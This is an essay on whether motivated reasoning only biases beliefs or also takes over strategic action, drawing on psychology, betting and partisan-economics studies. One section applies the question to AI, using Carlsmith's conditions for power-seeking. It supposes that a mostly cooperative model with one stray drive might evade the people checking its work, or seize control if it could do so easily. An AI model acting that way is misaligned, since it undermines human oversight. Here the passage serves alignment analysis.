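# Whether motivated cognition corrupts only beliefs or also commandeers strategic action

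## Two effects a desire can have, and how to tell them apart

In motivated reasoning, what a person wants to be true influences what they conclude. A smoker who wants to keep smoking may decide that the evidence against cigarettes is weaker than doctors claim. Psychologists have studied this bias for decades, mostly by measuring beliefs. But a desire can also shape what people do without distorting their beliefs. The same smoker may fully accept the medical evidence and still find clever ways to hide his smoking from his wife.

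In belief distortion, a desire changes what someone believes, and any plans they make then rest on wrong premises. In commandeering, a desire directs someone's general planning abilities toward satisfying it, even though the person as a whole does not endorse it. Commandeering is the stronger effect, because the person can see their situation accurately and plan with everything they know.

The difference matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Suppose an AI model cooperates with people in nearly everything but has one misaligned drive, meaning a tendency to pursue something its developers and users did not intend. If the drive only biases the model's judgement, the model will make slanted errors, but it is much more dangerous if the drive can direct its general ability to plan. People have conflicting desires and strong general planning abilities, and psychologists have studied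 them for far longer than anyone has studied AI models, so it makes sense to ask which of the two effects people show.

### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of several decades of experiments in social psychology, is the standard account of how desires affect beliefs. Kunda defines motivation as any wish or preference about how a particular piece of reasoning turns out. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants one particular answer.

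Accuracy goals tend to make people think harder. In a simulated murder trial run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, subjects who expected to justify their verdicts to others relied less on the evidence they saw first, but only if they were told before seeing any evidence that they would have to justify themselves. People who want to be right can still make mistakes. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information than others did. A wrong belief is therefore poor evidence by itself that anyone wanted to hold it.

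Someone with a directional goal, by contrast, wants to reach a certain conclusion. On Kunda's account, he searches memory for facts and rules that support it, and may combine them into new theories that support it further. He does not notice that the search is one-sided, but he can believe what he wants "only to the extent that reason permits", which means the case has to look good enough to persuade a dispassionate observer.

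Experiments show that a desire can shift people's beliefs about themselves, but only within limits. Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong led some extraverts and introverts to think that extraversion was an advantage, and others to think that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts shifted their self-descriptions towards the favoured trait, but whatever they had heard, the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. In related studies, people who had learned to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall times they had behaved like introverts, which is what a biased memory search would produce.

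Critics in the 1970s had argued that none of this required a motive, since people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions look plausible given what they already believe. Kunda's best reply draws on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having freely done something that reflects badly on oneself. People who agree to argue for a view they reject tend to agree with it more afterwards. When experimenters suppressed subjects' bodily arousal with a tranquilliser, this shift disappeared, and a purely cognitive explanation does not obviously account for why arousal would matter.

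Kunda left out of her review studies in which motivation regulated behaviour, unless the behaviour was itself a sign of biased reasoning. The review is therefore strong evidence that desires distort beliefs, but almost no evidence either way about whether they commandeer action. Kunda closes by warning that people who play down the early symptoms of skin cancer may die of it. In that example, a desire leads to disastrous conduct by first producing a false belief.

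Kunda also left open how much the desire influences reasoning, and she thought the existing experiments could not settle this. The desire might only prompt a leading question ("Am I extraverted?"), which the person then answers by looking for confirming instances, as people ordinarily do. Or it might keep the person trying one objection after another until they find a way to reject an unwelcome finding. Such persistence begins to look like planning, although it produces a conviction rather than a change in the world.

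### Three routes from a desire to a bad act

A desire can lead to a bad act by distorting a person's beliefs without impairing his planning. He wants something to be true, comes to believe it, and then acts sensibly on that mistaken belief. He would plan differently if he knew the facts.

When a desire commandeers strategic action, the person's beliefs may still be accurate. He wants something that conflicts with his other aims, and he finds ways to get it.

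An act can also come from impulse or habit, with no plan behind it. A habit is a response triggered by a cue, and it persists for a time even after its outcome has lost its value. Experimenters can test for this by making a reward less attractive and checking whether the behaviour declines, a method called outcome devaluation. A habit that produces no other way to get the outcome when the usual way is blocked has not taken over a person's planning, though people sometimes describe a strong habit as though something had taken them over.

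Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, offers one explanation of how a person could plan for an end he does not endorse. He compares the brain to reinforcement-learning systems, which are programs that learn from reward. He counts as a desire anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another, so "I can't resist another cigarette" is a desire just as "I want to get out of debt" is. In his model, a learning process attaches desirability to ideas by rough rules of thumb, and nothing ensures that the results are consistent. The same course of action can therefore look attractive or unattractive depending on how the person thinks about it, and he plans for whichever option looks best at the time.

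If that is right, commandeering needs no special mechanism, because any desire strong enough to outweigh the others can direct the planner. But this is a model of how minds might work, and Byrnes describes the claim that the brain picks the more desirable plan as almost a tautology. Only observation can settle whether people in fact carry out sustained, skilful planning in service of desires they don't endorse.

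### One bet, several explanations

Take a bet that costs 100 and pays 1,000 with probability 5%. The average payout is 50, so the bet loses 50 on average.

A misinformed gambler thinks his chance of winning is 15%, which would make the average payout 150 and his expected gain 50. He is only after the money, so he stops when he learns that the true chance is 5%.

An informed gambler knows that his chance of winning is 5%. He expects to lose 50, but he enjoys playing, and the enjoyment is worth 80 to him, so he comes out 30 ahead by his own valuation. Telling him the correct odds would not change his choice, because he already knows them. If he has no other use for the money, this is an ordinary hobby. But if the money was for the rent, his desire to play conflicts with his other desires, and he may plan how to hide the loss, for example by opening a second bank account or by inventing a car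 repair and mentioning the garage to make the story believable.

Someone watching the counter sees the same bet from both men. Write *p* for the chance of winning that a gambler believes in and *v* for the value he places on playing. He bets whenever

1,000*p* + *v* > 100.

A single bet shows that the sum is above 100, but not how much each part contributes. In a mixed case, a man who thinks the chance is 8% and values the play at 40 reaches a total of 120, so he bets. When he learns the true chance, his total drops to 90 and he stops, even though he would never have bet without his love of the game. A man who plays the machine every Friday out of habit may not be weighing anything.

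Economists have met this problem in studying racetrack betting. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, examined all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. Either bettors like risk enough to accept the larger losses, or they misjudge small chances.

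We can't tell these explanations apart from bets on which horse will win. Suppose, for illustration, that horses at odds of 19/1 win 4% of the time. The typical bettor may know this but place a high value on a big win. If losing the stake counts as 0 and not betting as 1, a win must count as 25 to make the bet as good as not betting. Or he may care only about average winnings and think the chance is 5%, at which the bet breaks even. Both explanations fit the bets exactly, and a matching pair can be found for every other set of odds. Snowberg and Wolfers call the two theories "observationally equivalent" on such data.

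They separated the two explanations, misjudged chances and love of risk, by looking at more complicated bets. An exacta is a bet on which horse will come first and which second. Bets on horses at odds between 4/1 and 9/1 all return roughly the same, a loss of about 18%. If misjudged chances explain the losses, an exacta on a 4/1 horse and a 9/1 horse should return about as much in either order. If bettors love risk, they would accept a worse return on the riskier order, with the 9/1 horse first. Misjudgement predicted the actual exacta prices better.

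That result favours mistaken belief, but it does not establish that the belief is motivated. People are generally bad at telling small chances from tiny ones, so they would misprice longshots whatever they hoped. There is a motivated version of this explanation, in which bettors write off some of their losses as unlucky exceptions, but racetrack prices are not enough to tell it from plain error. Snowberg and Wolfers also concede that what they call misperception could be read as a taste for certain kinds of gamble.

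The same difficulty arises outside gambling. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six imaginary proposers, one for each combination of two sets of preferences and three sets of beliefs about what the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, but two of those four care only about their own payoff and offer half because they expect lower offers to be rejected too often.

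Manski's remedy is to ask people what probabilities they have in mind. This would partly help with the two gamblers, but Manski mostly assumes that people's answers match their beliefs, and someone who is hiding his losses has a reason to answer falsely. A better procedure is to supply the correct information, check that the belief has changed, and then see what the person does. The check is essential because if the misinformed gambler hears "5%" and does not accept it, he will keep betting and will look to an observer just like a man who bets for pleasure.

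### Five tests for commandeering

A single choice is weak evidence that a desire has commandeered someone's strategic action, so showing that it has requires a pattern of evidence. The five tests below are meant for comparing the cases in later sections and are not an established psychological instrument.

1. The desire conflicts with the person's other aims. Without a conflict, the person is simply pursuing something he wants.
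2. The means change when circumstances change. If the betting shop closes, he finds another or goes online.
3. He uses general abilities, such as memory, arithmetic, foresight or a sense of what other people know, and not just a fixed routine.
4. His beliefs about the means stay accurate. He knows what the bet costs, what it pays and who reads the bank statements.
5. The pursuit persists through obstacles, including by concealment where other people would object.

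Applied to the gamblers, with a man who bets from habit for comparison, they give this result:

| Test | Misinformed gambler | Informed gambler who needs the money | Habitual gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with other aims | None that he can see | Yes | Often |
| Means change | Yes | Yes | Little |
| General abilities used | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Accurate beliefs about means | No | Yes | Beliefs matter little |
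| Persists and conceals | Until he learns the odds | Yes | Falters when the routine breaks |

Flexible means and the use of general abilities count against habit, but they don't rule out belief distortion, because a misinformed person can plan as cleverly as anyone. Conflict and accurate beliefs count against distortion. Concealment is perhaps the most telling sign, since hiding something well takes an accurate idea of what others know and what they would mind. It doesn't rule out distortion, though, because the misinformed gambler might hide his bets from a sceptical wife while fully expecting to surprise her with the winnings.

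Strategic action requires accurate beliefs only about the means. A gambler may hide his gambling expertly while telling himself that he will quit next month. He shows both effects at once, so scoring him as a pure case of either would be a mistake.

### Why the argument about AI needs commandeering

*When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes three groups of conditions an AI system must meet before it would try to gain power in ways nobody intended.

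The first group concerns agency. The system must be able to search over plans and choose among them, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from such a search. The plans it considers must include illicit ones, and it must stay coherent enough to carry out the one it chooses. People can lack this coherence, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then fail to go. Carlsmith also distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour driven by planning. A language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words by forecasting their effects, and people who can plan often act without planning.

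The conditions on motivation require the system to care at least somewhat about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to benefit from stolen computing resources.

A drive that only distorts beliefs does not itself meet the agency conditions. A model with such a drive could still do harm, for instance by consistently overrating its own work. But it would not be looking for ways to evade the people checking that work, and accurate information would tend to correct its beliefs. The more alarming prediction is that a mostly cooperative model might evade oversight for the sake of one stray aim. This could happen only if the aim can guide how the model searches for plans and carries them out.

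Commandeering is still not sufficient, because Carlsmith's third group of conditions, on incentives, must also be met. The illicit option has to be the better one given everything the system wants, and a single motive in its favor does not establish that. In Carlsmith's example, an employee could try to steal $10 million from her company, with even odds of success and a life on the run if it works. For theft to be the better option, her wish for the money has to outweigh her satisfaction with her job, her reluctance to lie and steal, and her fear of getting caught. In a mostly cooperative model, the cooperative motives would weigh against the stray one in the same way.

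If an AI system could seize control easily and by many different methods, it would have no reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a method that did not violate its scruples. A slight preference for power might then be enough to make it seize control. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible, though not obvious, that some future system will be in that position, and he adds that well-chosen scruples might rule out most of the methods.

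In less extreme cases, a single drive determines what someone does only if it has access to planning and outweighs their other motives. The informed gambler is a small-scale example. The bet would leave him 30 ahead, so he stays home if he foresees having to lie to his wife about it and the lie would set him back more than 30.

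## Biased judgement of medical results and political statistics

Kunda's review drew together many experiments in which people reached the conclusions they wanted. An experiment with a sham medical test is the simplest demonstration of how this can happen. A later experiment with a table of statistics seemed to show, more worryingly, that people who reason well use that skill to protect the beliefs they prefer. If so, desires could influence how people use their abilities even when the only result is a belief.

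### The saliva test

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

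*Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, a post on the research blog Decision Science News, carried the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of work by Ditto and Lopez. When a blank test strip meant bad news, people watched it for longer before they accepted the result, and they doubted the test more. Ditto and Lopez also had people judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information, one at a time, until they had made up their minds. People turned over more cards for a student they liked than for one they disliked.

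In both studies, the desire affects when people stop looking. They accept a welcome result quickly but keep searching an unwelcome one for a flaw. This can bias their beliefs even if they never misread anything. Suppose a medical test is wrong one time in ten and a careful check catches every mistake. Among 100 healthy people and 100 ill people, 10 of the healthy will be told they are ill and 10 of the ill will be told they are healthy. If people check only bad results, the 10 healthy people will discover the mistake but the 10 ill people will go on thinking they are well, so all the remaining errors will be in the direction people hoped for.

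### The same figures about skin cream and guns

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked whether people who are good with numbers are less prone to this sort of bias. They gave 1,111 American adults word problems to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with figures. Each person then read about a fictional study and decided which of two conclusions its results supported. Some read about a test of a cream for skin rashes, and others about a comparison between cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not.

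The results came in a small table, and *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* works through one version of it:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Subjects did not see the last column. Without it, the ban looks bad, because crime rose in 223 of the cities that had it and fell in only 75. Comparing 223 with 107, the number of cities without a ban where crime rose, also makes the ban look bad. But crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with the ban than of those without it, so these figures favour the ban. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. For half the subjects they swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer and left the arithmetic just as hard.

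Overall, 59% of people answered incorrectly. On the skin cream question, accuracy depended heavily on numeracy, and politics made no meaningful difference. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered the skin cream question correctly, but only 57% answered the gun ban question correctly.

Politics explained much of the drop, and being good with numbers seemed to make people more partisan. In Kahan and colleagues' statistical model, people who had solved seven of the numeracy problems were 45 percentage points (±14) more likely to read the table correctly if the figures favoured their side than if the figures contradicted it. Among people who had solved three, the gap was 25 points (±10).

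The proposed explanation is that numerate people did the full calculation only when they disliked the shortcut's answer. As in the saliva test, they would stop checking once they had an answer they liked. A liberal who glanced at the table above would think that the ban had failed. If she was good with numbers, she would look again, work out the shares and find that it had succeeded. If the headings were swapped, she would think at first glance that the ban had worked, and she would stop there because she liked that answer, even though it was wrong. A less numerate liberal would get both versions wrong, because she would lack the skill to correct her first impression even when she disliked it.

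The pattern is also evidence against the simpler explanation that people ignored the figures and gave their own side's answer. If they had, less numerate people would have done as well as more numerate people whenever their own side's answer was correct, but they did much worse.

If numerate people reason this way, their ability does not protect them from a desire's influence and may make its effects worse. The desire would determine when they use a general skill, which is part of what commandeering requires. Kahan and colleagues also argue that such reasoning serves the person well. One citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, but he could lose his friends if they disapprove of it. On this view, the reasoning harms the public, which has to settle its policies when citizens cannot agree on the facts. But then the desire has not turned the person against his own aims, because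 he wants to keep his friends and might well approve of the desire if he noticed it.

### What survived replication

One claim is that people read figures more accurately when the figures suit their politics, and another is that numerate people show this bias more strongly. A study may support the first claim and not the second, so reports of replication can be confusing.

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave a similar task about immigration to 746 people in Western Europe. They reported reproducing the motivated numeracy effect, but did not find that highly numerate people were more polarised. Only the second finding bears on whether a desire can direct how people use their abilities.

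Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, fixed their predictions and analysis before collecting data. Later writers classify the result differently. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count it as mixed, while a footnote in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the studies that did not find the effect.

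*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) did not find even the basic bias. The 1,114 participants read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever side the figures favoured.

Some failures to reproduce the original result might have come from weak samples. Ballarini and Sloman reported one such failure in 2017. A guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication, since its purpose was to test a way of reducing bias. Kahan and Peters argued that a proper test needed a large sample of typical Americans, and that small convenience samples might miss the effect.

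Stagnaro and colleagues tried to meet that demand. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the American population, after checking with one of the original authors that it was suitable. They used the original numbers and covered five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. This gap was the same at every level of numeracy, because more numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, the reverse of the original pattern. That reversal could be chance, so it does not show that numeracy cures the bias. The result for taxes came closest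 to the original pattern of a larger gap among the more numerate, but it could also be chance.

Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had reproduced the original result, in Australia, six other studies that had failed to, and three that had found mixed results. The largest and most representative test also found evidence against the claim that better reasoners are more biased, so that claim now has little support. The evidence still supports a moderate political bias, at least on some topics, but this bias does not seem to rely on skill with numbers. The original experiment's estimate was imprecise, with a difference of 20 points between its two gaps and a margin of error of 16.

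### An explanation without desire

Kunda's critics from the 1970s would say that the bias that survives can also be explained without desire. People usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so the evidence they dislike is mostly evidence they also find surprising. Even someone who only wanted the truth would have reason to examine surprising evidence more closely. In Edwards and Smith's (1996) detailed model of how people judge arguments, conflict with a prior belief is enough to make people scrutinize an argument more closely.

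The saliva test is open to this objection. Suppose 5% of people have the deficiency and the test is wrong 10% of the time. Of 1,000 people, 45 of the 50 with the deficiency get a bad result, and so do 95 of the 950 without it. About two thirds of the bad results are therefore wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the good ones. Someone who cared only about getting the answer right should still spend more time on a bad result. Ditto and Lopez chose at random what a blank strip would mean, but that doesn't solve the problem, because most people both hope and expect to be healthy.

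Prior beliefs can reasonably affect people's answers even on the gun table, where the question was only what the figures showed. A perfect calculator would have no use for them, but ordinary people make mistakes, and a surprising answer is a sensible reason to check one's working. A numerate person who checks will often find the mistake, so surprise alone could have produced the original pattern. Stagnaro and colleagues object that better reasoners might rely more on what they already believe about the topic, whatever side they are on.

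Expectations clearly affect these answers. In the original experiment, people did about 26 points better when the right answer was that crime had increased, after allowing for their politics and numeracy. This difference is about as large as the political gap among the less numerate subjects. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted it, and suggest that many people of all political views expected a gun ban to be ineffective. Maguire and colleagues also found large differences between two versions of the same table, particularly on a question about symptoms, although answers did not differ by party.

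Stagnaro and colleagues asked people what they believed beforehand and adjusted for it. The advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1, while an answer that matched people's prior belief gave a separate advantage of about 6 points. This is decent evidence that expectation doesn't fully explain the effect, but it isn't decisive, because one survey question measures a belief crudely and party membership may reflect prior beliefs that the question misses. People's politics were also not randomly assigned, and Democrats and Republicans differ in what they have read and whom they trust as well as in what they want.

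*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) examined how people revised their political beliefs after seeing new information, and compared the results with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the formula's answer. The study found little evidence that they were more prone to political bias. This agrees with the failed replications, although the task did not involve a table of figures.

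### Separating a wish from an expectation

Under Bayes' rule, the odds a person gives to a claim after seeing evidence equal his prior odds multiplied by the weight of the evidence. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning by contrast with this model. It occurs when a person lets his attachment to a group affect the weight he gives the evidence.

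But prior beliefs can also properly affect the weight people give to evidence when they aren't sure how far to trust its source. Suppose half of all studies are sound and report the truth, while the other half are worthless and are equally likely to report either answer. A new study reports that gun bans cut crime. A woman who was already 80% sure of this should now think it 62% likely that the study is sound. A man who was only 20% sure should think it 29% likely. She should trust the study about twice as much as he does, even if what they want to be true has no influence on either of them.

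Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way round this. He first gets each person's median estimate of some quantity, meaning the figure that the person thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. The person then receives a message that the figure is too high, or that it is too low, and judges whether the source is truthful. Let *q* be the chance he gave beforehand that it was. By his own estimate, a truthful source and an untruthful one are equally likely to send him either message, so after hearing that his figure is too low he should judge the chance of a truthful source to be

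½*q* / (½*q* + ½(1 − *q*)) = *q*.

The message should therefore not change his opinion of the source. If he trusts the source more when its message pleases him, his prior belief about the quantity cannot explain why. Thaler found the pattern that political motives would produce on questions about immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws.

This is better evidence than the gun table that a desire is influencing people's judgement. Explanations without desire are possible but strained. They would have to assume, for instance, that people expect false messages to go against their own side, or that the medians they report are inaccurate in a politically convenient direction.

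Comparing people's beliefs before and after new evidence can fail to reveal motivated reasoning. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, treats belief as a compromise between the conclusion a person wants and the one that is plausible. In a simple version of this idea, a wish multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Suppose the facts alone would lead a fan to give his team even odds of winning, but his hopes triple them to 3 to 1. News of an injury to the other team's goalkeeper doubles the odds, so he ends at 6 to 1. A stranger with no interest in the result who started at 3 to 1 would also end at 6 to 1, so the two men's responses to the news don't show which of them is hoping. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, also builds a model of motivated reasoning on Bayesian accounts of belief, so fitting a Bayesian formula to people's answers does not by itself show that they had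 no wish.

Thaler's design would not detect the fan's bias either if his hopes only raised his starting odds, because it takes people's starting beliefs as given. It detects only bias that arises when people judge the new message.

Experimenters can isolate the effect of the desire directly by giving it to people at random. Random assignment balances what people believed and read beforehand, so any later difference comes from what the experimenters did. The experiments in Kunda's review in which researchers praised extraversion to some people and introversion to others come close. But a student who expects to succeed, and hears that extraverts succeed, has some reason to think he is an extravert even if he doesn't care whether he is one. Debating tournaments that assign sides by lot avoid this problem because the draw is no evidence about which side is right.

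### The five tests

Desire probably does distort judgement in these studies, though Thaler's design supports this conclusion better than the saliva-strip study or the gun-control table study. None of them shows that motivated cognition also commandeers strategic action.

People taking the saliva test may have conflicting aims, because they hope to be well but also need to know if they are ill. The table study gives less reason to suspect such a conflict, and Kahan's account suggests that partisan reasoning serves the reasoner's interests.

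Numerate people seemed to do the arithmetic only when it helped their side, so it looked more likely that motivated cognition would pass the tests about changing means and using general abilities. They would have been using a skill flexibly to serve a wish, although it could only have given them a more comfortable opinion. The replications removed most of the reason to believe this. The remaining evidence is that people spent extra time on a test strip with an unwelcome result or an unflattering set of cards, which is a very limited form of strategy.

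The criteria of accurate beliefs and concealment are harder to apply here because participants had no plan to carry out. Ditto and Lopez measured how long people looked and how far they trusted the result. In the table studies, people chose between two sentences. Nobody had a goal they could pursue by another route if the first was blocked, or anyone to deceive, so the experiments could not have detected commandeering. They also do not show whether a biased answer would change what someone does, such as how a partisan spends his money after talking himself into optimism about the economy.

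The saliva test would have needed a second stage to provide evidence about planning. If a man who doubted his result went home and forgot about it, his wish would have changed his belief, and his conduct would have followed from that belief. If he instead told his wife the test was clear and hid the letter inviting him back to the clinic, he would probably have believed the result after all.

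## Whether partisan beliefs about the economy reach household spending

A partisan who talks himself into optimism about the economy may spend money he will later need, but only if he acts on what he says. Researchers can check this in the United States, because supporters of the two parties reverse their opinions of the economy when the presidency changes hands. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment measures how people think the economy is doing. Between 2020 and 2021, as Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump, the index rose from 67.5 to 96 among Democrats and fell from 100.7 to 58.5 among Republicans (Gigafact, 2024). If people budgeted according to their answers, Democrats should have started spending more and Republicans less.

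### Car sales and card spending after elections

Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2015), in *Government Economic Policy, Sentiments, and Consumption*, compared American counties before and after the presidential elections of 2000 to 2012. They measured opinions with the Michigan survey, in which about 500 people a month rate the government's job of fighting inflation and unemployment as good, fair or poor. They measured spending with new car registrations and, for the 2008 election, credit card records. They classified each county's politics by the share of its votes that went to the Republican candidate.

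Residents of Republican counties became more favourable towards government policy, relative to those of Democratic counties, when George W. Bush won in 2000, and less favourable when Barack Obama won in 2008. Both shifts occurred within a quarter of the election. In the statistical model, the difference between a county where nobody votes Republican and one where everybody does was 1.3 standard deviations in 2000 and 1.5 in 2008. There was no similar shift in 2004 or 2012, when the sitting president won. Mian and colleagues found no sign that incomes, taxes or government payments had moved in favour of the winners' counties, so partisans do not seem to have been reacting to changes in their own finances.

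People's opinions of government policy had an estimated effect close to zero on their actual spending. For 2008, the data ruled out a rise of 3.4 percentage points or more in the growth of card spending, and of 7 points or more in the growth of car buying, when opinion improved by one standard deviation. The method can detect a shock that matters to households, since a loss of housing wealth of one standard deviation during the collapse in house prices reduced card spending by 6 points and car buying by 12.

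These limits do not rule out a small effect. In 2008 the Republican vote was about 26% in a county at the tenth percentile and 64% in one at the ninetieth. That 38-point gap corresponds to a difference in opinion of about 0.57 standard deviations, so card spending in the two counties could have diverged by up to about 2 points without contradicting the data.

After Obama's victory, people in Republican counties became more likely to say it was a bad time to buy a car, but their car purchases did not fall relative to those elsewhere.

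*Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, 2023) reports the same pattern for 2016, with a large partisan shift in economic expectations and no effect on spending. *Trump supporters say they're optimistic. They're not spending*, an article from Sufi's business school, Chicago Booth, describes a 2017 draft of this work. Trump's election produced a relative jump in optimism eight to nine times as large as the one after Bush's election in 2000. Republicans told Gallup pollsters that their spending had risen by 6%, yet by June 2017 car buying had not increased in the counties that had voted heavily for Trump. If car registrations are a fair guide to spending, partisanship can influence what people say about their own recent behaviour as well as what they say about the economy.

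### Studies in which behaviour did follow party

Gerber and Huber (2009) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Partisanship and Economic Behavior*. Using quarterly taxable sales in each county, they found that consumption after a presidential election changed in line with the county's politics. But the relationship disappeared when McGrath (2017) re-analysed the data leaving out only Texas in 1996.

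Gerber and Huber also surveyed about 2,000 voters before and after the 2006 congressional elections, which the Democrats won. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pocketbook politics*, Democrats raised their planned vacation spending by an average of $286, or 20%, from $1,400, while Republicans lowered theirs. That would be a large increase if people carried it out, but these were only plans, and Republicans in 2008 also said they were put off buying cars.

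The evidence from 2016 is harder to dismiss. Krupenkin, Hill and Rothschild (2021), in *Do Partisans Make Different Investment Decisions When Their Party is in Power?*, matched the Bing searches of 222,457 people to the party each had named in an online poll. After the election, Democrats searched less for houses and cars, while Republicans' searches did not change. For houses, the fall was about half the size of the normal seasonal change between early January and late July. People search in private, so they have little reason to use a search to show loyalty. They may search less without buying less, but Krupenkin and colleagues also found that car registrations in New York State rose more in Republican ZIP codes than in Democratic ones in 2017. That conflicts with the flat car sales in the 2017 draft, which is stronger evidence about Americans in general because it covered counties across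 the country rather than one state.

In *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, Kamdar and Ray (2024) found that consumption rose in areas that leaned more Republican in the weeks after Trump's victory. They mostly measured goods that people buy often, and an increase lasting a few weeks might not show up in annual figures like those Mian and colleagues used for 2008. After the 2020 election, Republican households cut their consumption relative to Democratic ones, but this evidence is weaker because the two groups' spending had already diverged in March, when the pandemic began.

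These studies make a small or brief effect on spending plausible. None suggests that households changed their spending to match the large swings in what they told interviewers about the economy.

### The country's economy and one's own income

Perhaps partisans believe what they say about the economy but rarely need that belief when they decide what to buy. A Republican who expects a national recession under Biden may also know that his job is safe and so have no reason to cancel his holiday. Koh, Monninger and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, offer evidence for this from surveys around 12 presidential elections since 1980. Expectations about the national economy reversed along party lines when the presidency changed parties, but expectations about people's own finances and jobs barely did.

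The surveys seldom recorded party, so Koh and colleagues inferred it from age, education, region and similar details. Where they could check, they were right only 56.7% of the time. If the two parties were equal in size and the mistakes were random, errors at that rate would shrink any partisan gap to about 13% of its true size, and a modest gap in personal expectations could easily become too small to detect. But the same errors would shrink the gap in national expectations equally, so they can't explain why the national gap is so much larger than the personal one. Koh and colleagues also build the errors into their model.

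Kamdar and Ray find instead that people who are optimistic about the country are also optimistic about their own finances, and that a single scale from pessimism to optimism captures both. If they are right, an election should also change what people expect for their own finances, which makes it harder to explain why their spending stays flat.

Investment is a good test because share prices depend directly on how the economy does. Meeuwis, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice*, studied the financial records of millions of American households. After the 2016 election, likely Republicans moved more of their savings into shares and favored shares that rise and fall more sharply with the market, while likely Democrats moved into safe assets. Meeuwis and colleagues inferred party from ZIP codes, so the difference could have come from the conditions in which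 the two groups lived and worked. But it remained after detailed controls for local economic exposure, attitudes to risk and the need to insure against lost income.

Some people invested according to their partisan beliefs when the decision depended on the prospects of the whole economy. But a small share of households accounted for this result, and it does not show that anyone's wishes produced the beliefs. Meeuwis and colleagues think that investors interpreted the same public information through different models of the world. A Republican might honestly think that tax cuts raise profits, and a Democrat that tariffs reduce them. A Democrat with most of his savings in shares would be unlikely to want the market to fall, even if he expected it to.

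Partisan behaviour in the pandemic has even more possible explanations. Krupenkin and colleagues cite a study by Hunt Allcott and others (2020) as evidence that partisans differed in complying with public health recommendations, such as keeping away from other people. People might have gone out because they thought the virus was mild, because they couldn't do their jobs from home, or because cases were rare where they lived. Going out without precautions is also visible to neighbours, unlike a change in a pension fund, so people can do it to show which party they support, whatever they believe about the virus.

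### Paying people for correct answers

Some political scientists suspected that partisans did not believe their own survey answers. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by rewarding correct answers to factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree. For example, Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan, although it fell from 10.3% in 1981 to 4.1% in 1988. In the first experiment, described in the economics blog post *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), everyone answered the same questions, but some people also entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved their chances. The gap between the parties was smaller among people in the raffle. It shrank further in a second experiment that also paid people for admitting they didn't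 know.

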